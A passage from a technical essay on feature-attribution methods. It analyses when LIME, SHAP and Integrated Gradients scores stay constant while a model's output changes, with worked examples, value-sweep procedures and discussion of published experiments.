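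Garreau and von Luxburg found the same effect in a decision tree trained on a bump, and wrote that they "do not think that this is a desired behavior". They expect it to be less visible with many features, because a datapoint then rarely lines up with a bump.

### The coefficient for an additive model

We can work out what LIME's score measures for an additive model, f(x) = c + g1(x1) + ... + gm(xm). We assume for now that LIME draws infinitely many inputs, that all bins are equally likely, and that the regression is ordinary least squares without the ridge penalty.

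LIME draws each feature independently of the others. The weight is a product of one factor for each feature, namely 1 for a match and q = exp(−1/(2ν²)) for a mismatch, so the features remain independent after weighting. When a regression's yes/no indicators are independent, the coefficient of each one equals the average output when it is 1 minus the average output when it is 0. The effects of the other features have the same average in both cases, so they cancel. What remains is

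score of feature i = (mean of gi in the datapoint's bin) − (mean of gi over the other bins)

This formula does not include the kernel width because every input outside the datapoint's bin for feature i has the same factor q, which makes the second term a plain average. Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for additive models includes the width, but it simplifies to this one.

The theory applies when the model is bounded over the range of the training data, the datapoint lies in that range, there is no ridge penalty, and the weights have the default form above. The last condition matters most for whether a score is constant, because the datapoint's value would enter the calculation again if the weights depended on the actual distance between an artificial input and the datapoint. The other conditions are mild. In experiments on linear models with 10 and 20 features, using 5,000 inputs and the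 usual ridge penalty, the scores matched the theory closely.

Integrated Gradients is constant only where gi is flat, but LIME gives the same score throughout each bin, even if gi rises steeply, jumps or oscillates there. The values of gi inside the bin affect the score only through their mean. So a constant LIME score is not evidence that the output has stopped responding to the feature.

For models with interactions, the score is still a difference between two averages, but these are averages of the model's whole output, and they depend on the other features' bins and the kernel width.

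### Worked example: f(x) = 2x

Let the model be f(x) = 2x, with one feature that follows a standard normal distribution in the training data. The quartiles, −0.674, 0 and 0.674, divide the feature's range into four bins. The score for each bin is the mean of 2x in that bin minus the average of the means in the other three.

| Bin | Mean of x | Mean of 2x | LIME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −0.674 | −1.27 | −2.54 | −3.39 |
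| −0.674 to 0 | −0.32 | −0.65 | −0.87 |
| 0 to 0.674 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Above 0.674 | 1.27 | 2.54 | 3.39 |

For the highest bin, the other three means average (−2.54 − 0.65 + 0.65)/3 = −0.85, and 2.54 + 0.85 = 3.39.

LIME gives 0.70 and 3.00 the same score, 3.39, because both are in the highest bin, although the model's output is 1.4 for the first and 6 for the second. The value 0.66 is just below that bin's edge and scores 0.87, so the score almost quadruples from 0.66 to 0.70 while the output rises by only 0.08. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero would give 1.32, 1.4 and 6 for 0.66, 0.70 and 3.00, and the raw gradient would be 2 for all three.

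The package itself would return slightly different numbers, because LIME takes the parameters of a normal distribution from the training data in a bin, and cutting that distribution off at the bin's edges changes its mean. In the highest bin, the mean of the artificial values is about 1.38 instead of 1.27, which raises the score to about 3.67. In the bin below it, the score is about 0.88. Because the datapoint is one of the 5,000 inputs, the score for 3.00 would on average exceed the score for 0.70 by less than 0.004. That difference is far too small to notice, since repeated runs on one datapoint would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.03.

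On a linear model, LIME's score is the feature's weight times how far the mean of the datapoint's bin is above the average of all the bin means, multiplied by 4/3 because there are four bins. This is the same as SHAP's score for independent features, except that LIME replaces every value with the mean of its bin and multiplies the result by 4/3.

Smaller bins make the rounding finer. The package also offers ten bins, which give 0.70 a score of about 1.51 and 3.00 a score of about 3.90, again using bin means. But the highest of the ten bins starts at 1.28, and every value above that still gets the same score.

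In Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for a linear model, the score never falls as the feature rises when the weight is positive, because a higher bin has a higher mean. In the table, the scores rise from each bin to the next. The score can change sign when the feature crosses an edge, but only from negative to positive. Garreau and von Luxburg conclude from the sign change that LIME violates demand monotonicity, but their formula doesn't support this.

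### Proportional to the gradient, but not a gradient

In *Explaining the Explainer*, their first analysis of LIME, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) prove that the scores on a linear model are proportional to its partial derivatives. The later paper proves the same for LIME's default weights. At a given datapoint, doubling a feature's coefficient in the model doubles its score, and a feature with a zero coefficient scores zero. But the factor relating coefficient to score differs between features, because it depends on where the datapoint lies.

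One of their experiments used the model 10·x1 − 10·x2, with eight other features that the model ignored. The theoretical LIME scores were about 11.4 for x1 and −4.1 for x2, although the two slopes have the same size. The ignored features scored zero, up to sampling noise. Even on a linear model, then, ranking features by LIME score does not rank them by how sensitive the model is to each one.

In the first analysis, Garreau and von Luxburg kept the bins but weighted each artificial input by its true distance from the datapoint, rather than by the number of mismatched bins as the package does. With their weights, the score changes as the value moves within a bin, although they considered their distance a smoothed version of the package's with the same behaviour. For f(x) = 2x and a kernel width of 1, their formula gives a score of 2.32 at x = 0.70 and 2.67 at x = 3.00, while the default weights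 give the same score at both points.

With these distance-based weights, a feature that matters can also score zero. After weighting, the artificial values of a feature follow a normal distribution whose centre lies between the training mean and the datapoint's value. A narrower kernel moves the centre closer to the datapoint's value. At some widths, the centre can be at the middle of the datapoint's bin. By symmetry, the mean value inside the bin then equals the mean value outside it, so the feature scores zero.

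In the example above, take x = 0.5, which is in the bin from 0 to 0.674, whose middle is 0.337. At a kernel width of 0.69, the centre is also 0.337, so the score is zero for f(x) = 2x and would also be zero for f(x) = 2,000x. In the experiment with two active features, reducing the width from 1 to 0.53 removed x2 from the explanation, while x1 kept a non-zero score.

This cannot happen for linear models with the default weights, because the kernel width cancels out. But changing the number of bins can still reduce a feature's score to zero. With five bins and a symmetric distribution, the middle bin has the same mean as the other four combined, so every value in it scores zero whatever the feature's weight. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this on a linear model with ten features, trained on values spread evenly between −10 and 10. For a datapoint near the centre, the scores were clearly non-zero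 with four bins, but all ten were close to zero with five.

They object that a choice about binning should not erase a meaningful feature. This is right if one reads the scores as sensitivities. But if one reads them as contributions relative to a typical datapoint, a value near the middle should score near zero, and the four-bin version is odd because it treats a value just above the median as if it were well above it.

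When features interact, changing the kernel width can reverse the sign of a score under the default weights. Garreau and von Luxburg saw this in the model trained on the wine data. For example, in the product f(x1, x2) = x1·x2, the score for x1 is its difference in bin means times the weighted average of x2 over the artificial inputs. Suppose the four bins of x2 have means of −1, 1, 2 and 4, the datapoint is in the first of them, and x1 is in the highest bin of a standard normal distribution. At this datapoint, x2 is about −1, so raising x1 lowers the output. The default kernel is wide enough for the three positive bins to dominate the average of x2, so x1 scores about 2.0. With a width of 0.4, the datapoint's own bin dominates, and the score is about −1.0.

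Both scores stay constant while x1 varies within its bin. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend a wide kernel because its scores are less erratic and don't all shrink towards zero. In this example, the wide kernel's score has the wrong sign as a measure of how x1 affects the output for this datapoint.

### Without bins

Setting `discretize_continuous=False` turns off the binning of numerical features. LIME then draws each feature from a normal distribution with that feature's mean and standard deviation in the training data. It standardises the features by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and uses the standardised values to weight the inputs by their distance from the datapoint and to fit the linear model.

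If the model is linear, a linear fit can reproduce it exactly, regardless of where the inputs lie or how they are weighted. The coefficient of feature i is its weight in the model times its standard deviation, which is the same for every datapoint. In the earlier example, the model adds $2,000 to the price of a flat for every square metre. If sizes in the training data have a standard deviation of 25 square metres, LIME gives size a score of $50,000 for both a studio and a mansion. Dividing by 25 recovers the slope of $2,000.

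In a GitHub discussion opened by AdamBacon1257624653 (2018), the package's author explained that standardising makes the weights of different features comparable. It also makes a feature's attribution score depend on how much that feature varies in the training data, so two banks with the same model but different customers would get different attribution scores for the same applicant.

For a linear model, turning off the bins thus changes the score from constant within each bin to constant everywhere, with two exceptions caused by details of the package. One is that the ridge penalty has more effect when the inputs have little total weight, which happens when the datapoint is far from the training mean. For f(x) = 2x with a standard normal feature, the score is about 2.00 at x = 0 and 1.97 at x = 3.

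The second exception affects models with more than ten features, because the package shows only ten by default. According to the documentation, it chooses them by the size of each coefficient times the datapoint's value for that feature, which is a measure of contribution. The score it then displays is the coefficient alone, a measure of sensitivity. With standardised features, the value is the distance from the training mean in standard deviations. A feature close to its mean can therefore disappear from the list, and return with its usual score when its value moves away from the mean.

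On a nonlinear model, the score without bins responds to the datapoint, but often only weakly. After weighting, the artificial inputs follow a normal distribution centred between the training mean and the datapoint. For a smooth model, the score is the average slope over this distribution, in standardised units. With the default kernel width, the centre lies 64% of the way from the mean to the datapoint for one feature but only 15% of the way for ten, because the default width grows with the number of features.

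Suppose a model with ten features includes the capped term min(x1, 1), and x1 has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. At x1 = 3, which is above the cap, the raw gradient with respect to x1 is 0. LIME without bins still gives x1 a score of about 0.72 there, compared with 0.86 at x1 = 0, because most of the points LIME samples lie below the cap in both cases.

The package can centre its samples on the datapoint with the setting `sample_around_instance`, and *LIME and Neighborhood* mentions local sampling as an alternative to LIME's weighting. In the code, this setting has no effect on numerical features while binning is on, so changing it alone leaves the explanations the same. On a linear model it makes no difference even without binning, because the slope is the same everywhere.

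Other software handles binning differently. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that the R package iml does not bin features, and that another, localModel, chooses its bins separately for each datapoint. Two people who say they used LIME may therefore have scores that respond quite differently to a feature's value.

### Text and images

For text and images, LIME also fits a linear model to ones and zeros, but here a 1 means that an artificial input keeps a particular part of the datapoint. In a text, the parts are the distinct words, and LIME creates new texts by removing some of them. In an image, the parts are superpixels (small patches of similar colour), and LIME picks about half of them at random and replaces them with another colour.

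LIME doesn't bin images or text, which removes the main cause of constant scores. A 1 in LIME's binary input stands for the datapoint's actual pixels in an image, whereas in a table it stands for any value from the datapoint's bin. The pixel values therefore affect the model's outputs and hence the scores. Word counts likewise affect the scores for a text model that is linear in them. If removing a word removes every copy of it, the word's score is the model's weight for that word times the number of times it occurs.

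Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, derived the scores for a linear image model. Switching on a patch changes each of its pixels from the replacement colour to its actual value. The output changes by the pixel's weight times that difference, so the score for patch J is

score of patch J = Σ wu·(xu − ru), summed over the pixels u in J

where r is the replacement image. Each term is the Integrated Gradients score of a pixel, with r as the baseline. On a linear model, LIME's score for a patch is therefore exactly the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores of its pixels. For nonlinear models there is no such exact equality, but Garreau and Mardaoui found in experiments that the two are similar if the model is sufficiently smooth.

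LIME's scores, like those of Integrated Gradients, depend heavily on the baseline. By default, LIME replaces each patch with its own average colour. Since the pixels in a patch have similar colours, the replacement may change very little. Garreau and Mardaoui warn that an important patch can then score close to zero. For example, suppose a model returns the average brightness of a greyscale image. Replacing a patch with its average leaves the output unchanged, so every patch scores zero, however bright it is. If the replacement colour were black, each patch's score would rise in proportion to its brightness.

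LIME's scores for an image can also stay constant because the model's output does. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a detector that returns 1 if every pixel of a given shape is brighter than a threshold and 0 otherwise. If the shape is present and spread over three patches, each patch scores about 1/4, because it affects the output only when the other two are switched on, which happens a quarter of the time. Their experiments on a handwritten digit, with black as the replacement colour, agreed with this. Making the shape brighter doesn't change the output, so the scores stay the same.

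## How to test whether a score responds to the value

The formulas so far apply to models simple enough to write down. For a trained network or a forest of decision trees, it is easier to run a value sweep, which means changing one feature's value while keeping everything else the same, and recording the model's output and the feature's score. This works for any model and attribution method that one can run.

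The half of the test that tracks the model's output is well established. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots, which show how the output for one observation varies with one feature. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) uses them to show how one patient's predicted risk changes as one measurement varies. A value sweep adds the feature's score to the same plot.

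### The procedure

1. Choose a datapoint, a feature and the output to explain.
2. Choose a grid of values that the feature could plausibly take, given the datapoint's other features. Place the values close together wherever the model or the method might change abruptly, for example at LIME's bin edges.
3. Fix the other features, the baseline or background data, and all of the method's settings.
4. Run the model and the method at every value on the grid. If the method is random, repeat it with several seeds (the numbers that determine its random draws), using the same seeds at every value.
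5. Plot the output and the unscaled score against the feature's value.

The plot must show the same output that the method explains. In *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019) point out that a lender who approves a fixed share of applications cares about an applicant's rank, not the model's raw score. The rank can level off while the raw score keeps rising, so plotting the rank next to an attribution of the raw score would suggest a mismatch that doesn't exist.

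Fixing the background data matters most for SHAP. *VARSHAP* (2025) reports SHAP scores for the point (0, 0) in two datasets that differed only far from that point. From one dataset to the other, one feature's score rose and the other's went from positive to negative. So if software draws a new background sample for each value on the grid, a score can change for reasons unrelated to the feature.

### Reading the two curves

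| Output | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Flat | Integrated Gradients for a capped feature above its cap |
| Flat | Changing | The average gradient for the same feature |
| Changing | Flat | The raw gradient of a linear model, or LIME within a bin |
| Changing | Changing | Integrated Gradients on a linear model |

If both curves are flat, the score is consistent with the output, but this is weak evidence that the method responds to the feature, because a method that always returned 7 would also produce a flat score curve. If possible, the grid should extend to values where the output changes.

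A score can stay flat while the output changes for several reasons. If the output is a straight line whose slope equals the score, the method is measuring sensitivity. For LIME without bins, the score is instead the slope times the feature's standard deviation. If the score is flat except for jumps at quartiles of the training data, the cause is LIME's binning. If the method is Integrated Gradients, the feature probably interacts with others in a way that cancels out along the path, as in the product x1·x2 with a baseline of (0, −2). Repeating the sweep with another baseline will usually reveal this.

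When both curves change, we can subtract the score from the output to check how closely the score follows it. For a method that satisfies completeness, the difference is the output at the baseline plus the scores of all the other features. With a baseline of zero and x2 = 1, the linear model 3·x1 + 2·x2 + 5 outputs 3·x1 + 7 and the Integrated Gradients score of x1 is 3·x1, so the difference is 7 at every value of x1. For the product x1·x2 with the same baseline and x2 = 2, the output is 2·x1 and the score is x1. The difference grows with x1 because Integrated Gradients assigns half of the credit for the interaction to x2.

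If the score changes while the output stays flat, the method may be redistributing credit between features, or the grid may be too coarse. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) considers the function |x1 − x2| with a baseline of zero. If x1 = 1, the output is 0.05 at both x2 = 0.95 and x2 = 1.05, but the score for x2 rises from −0.95 to 1.05. A grid with steps of 0.1 could therefore show a flat output and a score that jumps by 2, while a finer grid would show the output falling to zero at x2 = 1 and rising again. The jump in the score is still real, because the straight path from the baseline lies entirely on one side of the line x1 = x2 or entirely on the other. According to the paper, such jumps cannot occur if the model's slopes change gradually.

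### The threshold experiment

Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, carried out a value sweep on a model with a threshold:

f(x1, x2) = 2·x2² if x1 > 0, and −x2² otherwise

The experiment fixed x2 at 2 and varied x1, so the output was −4 up to x1 = 0 and 8 above it. The reference data for each feature came from a standard normal distribution. The scores were averaged over ten runs and plotted with 95% confidence intervals.

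LIME and SHAP both gave x1 a score that was constant on each side of the threshold at zero. We can derive the SHAP scores by hand from the model's average output when neither feature, one of them, or both are fixed at their actual values. In the reference data, x1 is positive half the time and x2² averages 1.

| Revealed | Average output if x1 > 0 | Average output if x1 ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
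| x1 only | 2 | −1 |
| x2 only | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 8 | −4 |

For a positive x1, revealing x1 before x2 raises the average from 0.5 to 2, a change of 1.5. Revealing it after x2 raises the average from 2 to 8, a change of 6. The SHAP score is the mean of the two changes, 3.75. For a negative x1, the changes are −1.5 and −6, so the score is −3.75. Only the sign of x1 enters the calculation, so its distance from zero doesn't affect the score.

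The score for x2 also depends on the sign of x1, even though x2 is always 2. It is 3.75 when x1 is positive and −0.75 when x1 is negative. The scores for x1 and x2 add up to 7.5 in the first case and −4.5 in the second, as they should, because these are the outputs (8 and −4) minus the average output of 0.5.

LIME's score for x1 is constant above zero partly because LIME does not use a value's position within its bin. Quartile bins would still allow a different score for each of the two bins above zero. Those scores are equal because the model treats the two bins identically, and because its threshold happens to coincide with the data's median, which is a bin edge. With the package's default settings, LIME's score for x1 should be about 2.4 above zero and −2.4 below it.

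The model's output is flat on each side of the threshold, and so are the LIME and SHAP scores for x1. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues expected x1 to have a larger score near the threshold, and concluded that LIME and SHAP capture global model behaviour. Their own method, Neighbourhood SHAP, compares the datapoint with similar ones, and it gave x1 a score that shrank with distance from zero. The experiment is evidence against LIME and SHAP only if their scores should measure how close x1 is to the threshold.

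Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also tested a linear model fitted to inputs near the datapoint. For x1 between −0.4 and 0, it gave x2 a clearly positive score, even though x2 lowers the output there. They explain that the neighbourhood extends across the threshold, so inputs on the other side, where x2 has a stronger and positive effect, dominate the fit.

### Integrated Gradients at the threshold

The paper did not test Integrated Gradients, but we can calculate the scores it would give. With (−1, 0) as the baseline and (1, 2) as the datapoint, the output rises from 0 to 8, so the scores should add up to 8.

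Along the straight path, x1 = −1 + 2α and x2 = 2α. The path crosses the threshold at α = 0.5, where x2 = 1. The slope in x2 is −2·x2 = −4α before the crossing and 4·x2 = 8α after it. Integrating over α gives −0.5 for the first half of the path and 3 for the second, so the average gradient is 2.5. Multiplying by the change in x2, which is 2, gives x2 a score of 5.

The slope in x1 is zero on both sides of the threshold, and automatic differentiation, which software uses to compute slopes, misses the jump there. So x1 scores 0 and the total is 5 instead of 8. The missing 3 is the output's jump from −1 to 2 where the path crosses the threshold.

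Completeness fails here because the model is not continuous. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) shows that even the conditions Sundararajan and colleagues state for completeness are too weak. Its counterexample is Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that rises from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere. Such functions are unlikely in practice, but jumps are common. A decision tree's output changes only in jumps, and Merrill and colleagues note that Integrated Gradients cannot be applied to decision trees. Software that returned zero slopes for a tree would give every feature a score of zero, whatever its value.

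Merrill and colleagues' extension of Integrated Gradients handles jumps separately. When the path crosses a jump in a single feature, that feature receives the entire change, according to *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020). In our example, x1 would receive the missing 3.

A neural network would approximate the threshold with a steep but continuous rise. Completeness then holds, and x1 receives roughly the size of the jump at the point where the path crosses zero. For a positive x1, the crossing is at x2 = 2/(1 + x1). The jump there is 3·x2², so

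score of x1 ≈ 12/(1 + x1)²

This is 3 at x1 = 1, as before, and it falls as x1 moves away from the threshold. For negative values of x1 the path never crosses zero, so the score is about 0. The full sweep, with the same baseline, looks like this:

| x1 | Output | Raw gradient | SHAP | LIME (approx.) | Integrated Gradients, steep rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −4 | 0 | −3.75 | −2.4 | 0 |
| −0.1 | −4 | 0 | −3.75 | −2.4 | 0 |
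| 0.1 | 8 | 0 | 3.75 | 2.4 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 3.75 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 3.75 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

The Integrated Gradients score has the property that Ghalebikesabi and colleagues wanted, at least on the positive side, but not because it measures closeness to the threshold. When x1 is large, the path crosses zero early, while x2 is still small and the jump is small too. The rest of the increase along the path goes to x2, whose score rises from −1.9 at x1 = 0.1 to 6.7 at x1 = 2, although x2 and the output stay the same.

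The pattern depends on the baseline. With the common choice of (0, 0), the path starts at the threshold, where x2 is zero and there is no jump to attribute to x1. Integrated Gradients then gives x1 a score of about zero at every value and gives x2 the whole 8 or −4. These scores add up correctly, so the completeness check passes. Only the sweep shows that changing x1 can change the output by 12 while x1's score stays the same.

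The steep rise is also easy to miss numerically. If it spans 0.01 in x1, it takes up only 1/200 of the path from x1 = −1 to x1 = 1. A sum over 50 points could skip it, or overstate it if one of the points landed on it, but the completeness check would detect either error here.

### Separating a response from noise

SHAP and LIME usually rely on random samples, so their scores vary from run to run even when nothing else changes. Garreau and von Luxburg therefore typically ran LIME 100 times on each datapoint and plotted the spread of the scores.

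Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, used this variation as a baseline. He trained a random forest of 200 trees to predict whether people in a US census dataset earned more than $50,000. He then kept the forest fixed and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age range. With three ranges of equal width, for example, everyone under about 41 became 29. He computed explanations for 120 people before and after the replacement, using KernelSHAP (a sampling version of SHAP) and LIME with its own binning turned off. He measured the noise floor by rerunning each method on the original ages with different seeds and recording how much the score for age changed.

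The median change on rerunning was 0.00036 for SHAP and 0.00226 for LIME. The table compares these noise floors with the median change from replacing the ages. (The two methods use different units, so only the ratios are comparable.)

| Age ranges | SHAP change | Ratio to noise floor | LIME change | Ratio to noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 0.0215 | 59 | 0.0073 | 3.2 |
| 5, equal width | 0.0033 | 9.1 | 0.0013 | 0.59 |
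| 10, equal width | 0.0012 | 3.4 | 0.0001 | 0.06 |
| 3, quantiles | 0.0062 | 17 | 0.0026 | 1.15 |
| 5, quantiles | 0.0036 | 9.9 | 0.0022 | 0.99 |
| 10, quantiles | 0.0009 | 2.4 | 0.0002 | 0.10 |

The change in SHAP's score exceeded its noise floor in all six cases, but the change in LIME's score did so in only two. Without comparing the changes with the noise floor, all six LIME results would have looked like responses to the change in age.

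LIME can respond to a changed value even when the ratio is below 1. Patel used the same seeds before and after replacing the ages, which cancelled most of the noise. The noise floor, however, compares runs with different seeds. At a ratio of 0.06, someone comparing two ordinary LIME runs could not have detected the response.

A value sweep should use the same seeds at every value on the grid to reveal small responses, and different seeds at a single value to measure the noise. In the earlier example f(x) = 2x, the average difference between default LIME's scores at 0.70 and 3.00 is far smaller than the noise between runs. With independent seeds, it would take at least 450 runs at each value to distinguish the two scores reliably. With the same seed, the two runs share all of their artificial inputs except the datapoint itself, so any difference between the scores comes from that one input.

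At least for SHAP, Patel's experiment changes the reference along with the feature's value, so the change in the score combines both effects. He proves that replacing the ages in this way is equivalent to explaining the original model with rounded ages in both the datapoint and the background data. Rounding only the datapoint's age would separate the two effects. The experiment also covers just one feature of one dataset and one type of model, so the ratios may not apply elsewhere.

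The change in the score for age had a correlation of 0.42 to 0.76 with the change in the predicted probability for SHAP, but only −0.16 to 0.24 for LIME. Patel offers three explanations for this difference. The first is that SHAP scores must add up to the output minus the average output, so a change in the output has to appear in some feature's score. LIME without bins measures a slope, and the constant term of its linear model can absorb a shift in the output. The second is that LIME's linear fit smooths over the steps between age ranges, and the third is that LIME's noise hides a response of similar size. The correlations support the first explanation, but Patel's data are not enough to tell which of the three is right.

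### Percentages and rankings

Rescaling the scores can change the result of a sweep. When Patel divided each score by the sum of the absolute scores, LIME's response exceeded its noise floor in one case instead of two.

In the threshold experiment, the SHAP score for x1 has the same size, 3.75, on both sides of zero. Its share of the total is 50% on the positive side, where x2 also scores 3.75, but 83% on the negative side, where x2 scores −0.75. A chart of percentages would make x1 look more important when it is negative, although only the score for x2 has changed in size. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest this kind of rescaling for comparing standard SHAP with Neighbourhood SHAP, whose scores add up to different totals. It is useful for that comparison, but a sweep should also show the unscaled scores.

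Comparing only the rankings of features misses even more of the changes in their scores. In Patel's experiment, the three features with the largest scores were typically the same before and after he replaced the ages, and the median rank correlation never fell below 0.979. Yet for 45% to 94% of people, the SHAP score for age changed by more than it did in 95% of reruns, while the predicted class stayed the same. The rank of age itself was less stable. With three ranges of equal width, it shifted by at least one place for 80% of people under SHAP and 62% under LIME, although the median shift was zero in the other five cases.

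### Bin edges

If all the grid values lie in one of LIME's bins, the score will look constant everywhere. If the grid has one value in each bin, the score may appear to follow the output closely. To reveal the steps in LIME's score, a grid needs several values in each bin and a pair of values close to each edge.

The threshold experiment made LIME look more accurate than it is, because the model's threshold coincided with a bin edge. If we move the threshold from 0 to 0.3 and change nothing else, the output jumps from −4 to 8 at x1 = 0.3, inside the bin from 0 to 0.674. With the package's default settings, LIME's score for x1 should be about −1.9 below zero, 0.8 from 0 to 0.674, and 3.0 above that. The score therefore jumps at 0 and 0.674, where the output is flat, and stays the same at 0.3, where the output jumps by 12. Before interpreting a jump in a LIME score, one should use the range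 printed next to the score to check whether the jump occurs at a bin edge.

### When LIME behaves like the gradient

If LIME doesn't bin the features and samples close to the datapoint, a sweep of its score can look almost the same as a sweep of the raw gradient. Busch, Zečević and colleagues (2022) found this in *Attributions Beyond Neural Networks* while studying linear programs, which are problems of finding the best point that satisfies a set of linear constraints. For a linear program with two variables, they trained seven-layer networks on 100,000 random points. Each network learned a different property of a point, such as whether it satisfied the constraints or how far it was from the nearest corner of the permitted region. They then plotted the attributions over a grid of 100 by 73 points, sweeping both features at once.

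As they reduced the distance over which LIME sampled, its maps became nearly indistinguishable from those of the raw gradient, which they call saliency. They conjecture that the two become identical as that distance approaches zero. They compared the maps visually and did not measure the remaining difference, but the conjecture is plausible because a smooth function is almost linear at close range. Garreau and von Luxburg also cite a 2021 result by Agarwal and colleagues that LIME without bins gives explanations similar to those of gradient-based methods. None of this applies to LIME's default settings for tabular data.

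Busch and colleagues did notice that LIME's scores became smaller as the sampling distance shrank, because of the penalty in ridge regression. Suppose LIME draws 1,000 equally weighted samples, spread evenly within a distance p of the datapoint, and uses a penalty of 1. For a linear model with one feature, the score is about 99.7% of the slope if p = 1, 77% if p = 0.1, and 3% if p = 0.01. A flat line of scores near zero can therefore mean the samples were too close together for the size of the penalty, even if the slope is steep.

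The study also supports testing more than one value. Near a maximum of the output, the gradient is positive on one side, zero at the top and negative on the other. Busch and colleagues warn that someone who saw only one of these points could draw the wrong conclusion about the feature. In the network that learned whether a point satisfied the constraints, the gradient was small almost everywhere but extreme very close to the boundary, because the network approximated the jump there with a steep slope. A coarse grid of test values could miss such a spike.

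### Implausible inputs

Varying one feature while holding the others fixed can produce inputs that never occur, such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate. The model's output for such an input may be arbitrary, because the training data did not constrain it. A change in the curves at such inputs is therefore weak evidence of how the model treats real people.

*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) suggests limiting an ICE curve to the values that are consistent with the datapoint's other features, or marking that part of the curve with a solid line. This range was easy to find in the paper because the data was simulated. With real data, one has to estimate which values of the feature occur together with the other features' values. The feature's overall minimum and maximum are not enough, because two values can each be common but rarely occur together, such as an age of 17 and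 a doctorate.

The attribution method may run the model on implausible inputs even when every value on the grid is plausible. SHAP combines values from the datapoint with values from the background data, and LIME draws each feature independently. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues illustrate the problem for SHAP with data that lie on a ring. If the datapoint is (1, 0) and a background point is (0, 1), the combinations are (1, 1) and (0, 0), neither of which is on the ring. Integrated Gradients has the same problem, because a straight path between opposite sides of the ring passes through the empty centre. A score can therefore change along the grid because of how the model behaves on inputs that never occur, even if the output curve is computed only from realistic inputs.

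## When a constant score is correct and when it misleads

LIME's default settings give the values 0.70 and 3.00 the same score in the model f(x) = 2x, although the outputs are 1.4 and 6. The objection to such a score can take the form of an argument:

1. An explanation of a single prediction should state what the datapoint's own feature values did to the output.
2. If two values of a feature lead to different outputs while everything else stays the same, they did different things.
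3. A score that is the same for both values cannot state both of these things.
4. The score therefore describes how the model behaves over a range of inputs, and does not explain the prediction for this datapoint.

The argument applies only to scores that stay constant while the output changes. Its third step assumes that the reader sees only the scores. Most of the disagreement is about the first step, because someone asking for an explanation may want to know something other than how the current values affected the output.

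### Same explanation, same prediction

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) turns the idea behind the third step into a measurable criterion for classifiers. An explanation method is consistent if datapoints that get the same explanation also get the same prediction. Its consistency at a datapoint is the proportion of datapoints with the same explanation that also have the same predicted class. The average over the population is the method's global consistency. This equals the success rate of someone who sees only the explanation and guesses the predicted class at random, in proportion to how often each class occurs with that explanation.

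Suppose a bank's linear model approves half of all applicants, and the bank explains each decision with the raw gradient of the model's score. Every applicant gets the same explanation, but two random applicants share a decision with probability only 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so the explanation doesn't help distinguish approved applicants from refused ones. Dasgupta and colleagues note that a gradient determines a function only up to an additive constant, and that the explanation must include this constant to be consistent. Adding the linear model's intercept would not be enough, because it is also the same for everyone, so the reader needs the applicant's own values or the output itself.

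LIME with bins fails less badly. Suppose a model with one normally distributed feature approves the top 10% of values. Everyone in the highest quartile bin gets the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, but the model approves only 40% of them. Consistency is 0.4 for approved applicants, 0.6 for refused applicants in the same bin, and 1 for everyone else, so the average is 0.88.

Dasgupta and colleagues give this kind of case as one reason LIME is not perfectly consistent, because datapoints with the same simplified representation get the same linear model even if their predictions differ. They also give an example with a model that returns one class if two features have the same sign and another if they don't. The points (2.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5) belong to different classes, but at both points LIME gives the first feature a score of zero and the second a score of 0.44. This example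 is weaker than it looks, because LIME explained the class the model predicted at each point, so the two sets of scores are for different outputs. If LIME had explained the same class at both points, the symmetry of the model implies that the second feature's scores would have been 0.44 and −0.44.

SHAP is perfectly consistent because its scores add up to the output minus a number that is the same for all datapoints, so two datapoints with the same scores must have the same output. The same reasoning applies to Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline.

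But perfect consistency is easy to achieve. A rule that always credited the whole output to the first feature would achieve it, as would one that gave every datapoint a different random list of numbers. The criterion also applies to the whole list of scores, whereas the objection is about one feature. For the product x1·x2 with x2 fixed at 2 and a baseline of (0, −2), Integrated Gradients gives x1 a score of zero at every value and credits its effect to x2. The list as a whole is consistent, but the constant score for x1 is very misleading because only x1 is changing the output.

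Consistency is also hard to measure when explanations rarely repeat. On a census dataset, the estimate for SHAP was 0.02, far below its true value of 1, because almost no two people had the same scores. Cutting the scores to one decimal place raised the estimate to 0.95, compared with 0.77 for LIME. On a chess dataset, SHAP's estimate stayed at zero even after the scores were cut in the same way, because every list of scores was still different.

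### What a constant score can get right

Someone who asks the sensitivity question has no reason to accept the first step of the argument. If a model adds $2,000 to the price of a flat for every square metre, a buyer who asks what one more square metre would cost should get the same answer for a small flat as for a large one. A score that varied with the flat's size would be wrong. The slope also describes similar flats, but it is still true of the flat in question.

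This reply doesn't justify LIME's default score. For f(x) = 2x, that score is 3.39 in the highest bin and −3.39 in the lowest, although the slope is 2 in both. The score is closer to the contribution of a typical value in the bin, whose range LIME prints next to it. On average, being above 0.674 raises the output by 3.39 compared with being in another bin, but this overstates the contribution of an input of 0.70, which is barely above the bin's edge.

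One can also challenge the third step, because the reader of an explanation usually knows the feature values as well as the scores. With a linear model, a loan applicant who has the weights and her own application form can multiply each weight by the difference between her value and a reference value to get each feature's contribution. The weights can be the same for every applicant because everything specific to her is on the form.

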